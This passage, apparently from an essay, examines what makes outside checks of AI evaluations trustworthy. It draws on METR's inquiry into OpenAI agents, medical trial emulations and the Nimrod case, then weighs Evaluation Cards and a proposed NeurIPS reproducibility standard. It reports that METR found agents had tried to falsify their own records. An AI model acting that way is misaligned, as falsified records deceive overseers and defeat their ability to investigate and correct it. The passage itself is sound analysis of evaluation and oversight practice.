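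OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have.

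### What separated the good reconstructions from the bad

Medicine offers the strongest evidence that complete records help. Emulations agreed with trials much more often when the databases contained what the trial had measured, and no protocol could make up for insurance data that didn't record a treatment begun in hospital. More complete records also improved METR's inquiry, when OpenAI supplied transcripts from agents that hadn't necessarily attacked anyone.

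The benefit of fixing a protocol before analysing outcomes is harder to demonstrate. The 2026 review found no sign of it, though its data were poorly suited to the question. The main argument for it is that searching through results can produce a false finding from almost any data. METR's investigators fixed their questions in advance but worked out much of the analysis as they went. This was sensible for an incident that nobody yet understood, but it makes their counts less reliable than their description of what happened.

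The checker's effort and access limit how useful an outside check can be. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser. METR's investigators had less formal authority, but they questioned the data they received and asked for more.

The Nimrod's engineers also had no real chance of reaching an unwelcome answer. RCT-DUPLICATE could fail publicly because anyone could compare its estimates with the trials' results, and it did fail several times. METR reported that agents had tried to falsify their own records, a finding that was presumably unwelcome to OpenAI. But the agreement excluded the question that might have embarrassed the company most, whether its safeguards were adequate.

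These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much each condition contributed. The refund company could meet all four conditions with its stored transcripts, if it gives the plan to an outsider and accepts the result. It would be taking a risk, since even an agent that meets the company's claim could fail the test.

### What evaluators might record in future

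Two proposals from 2026 would give later investigators better material. One, Evaluation Cards by Reuel and colleagues, gathers published results into one standard record. Each card shows whether a report includes the settings needed to repeat a test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score and whether other scores are comparable.

The researchers applied the cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the scores they checked. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

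The cards would therefore improve the records and show where an outside check is missing, though they wouldn't provide that check. They would be less useful for establishing that a protocol was written before the test. The researchers' full framework covers preregistration and pilot runs, but the cards are based on what evaluators publish, and commitments made before a test are left to separate registration systems. Unpublished informal checks wouldn't appear on the cards.

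In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, set stricter rules for papers that call an advanced model safe enough. Researchers submitting such a paper would have to list each safety claim, its scope, its uncertainties and the materials others need to evaluate it. They would release those materials publicly or, if that would be dangerous, show them to a confidential panel. If they could do neither, they would have to weaken the claim. They could mention a restricted test as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

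This would provide the outside check that the cards lack, and people who repeat a test can get a result that its developer doesn't like. It would also prevent a claim from going beyond its evidence, as the Nimrod's did. But it would apply only to conference papers, and developers often use documents they publish themselves to announce that a model is safe. It also wouldn't ensure that researchers wrote the protocol before seeing the results, because they would complete the list when they submit the paper. A team could probably satisfy both proposals even if it ran an evaluation five times and reported only the best run.
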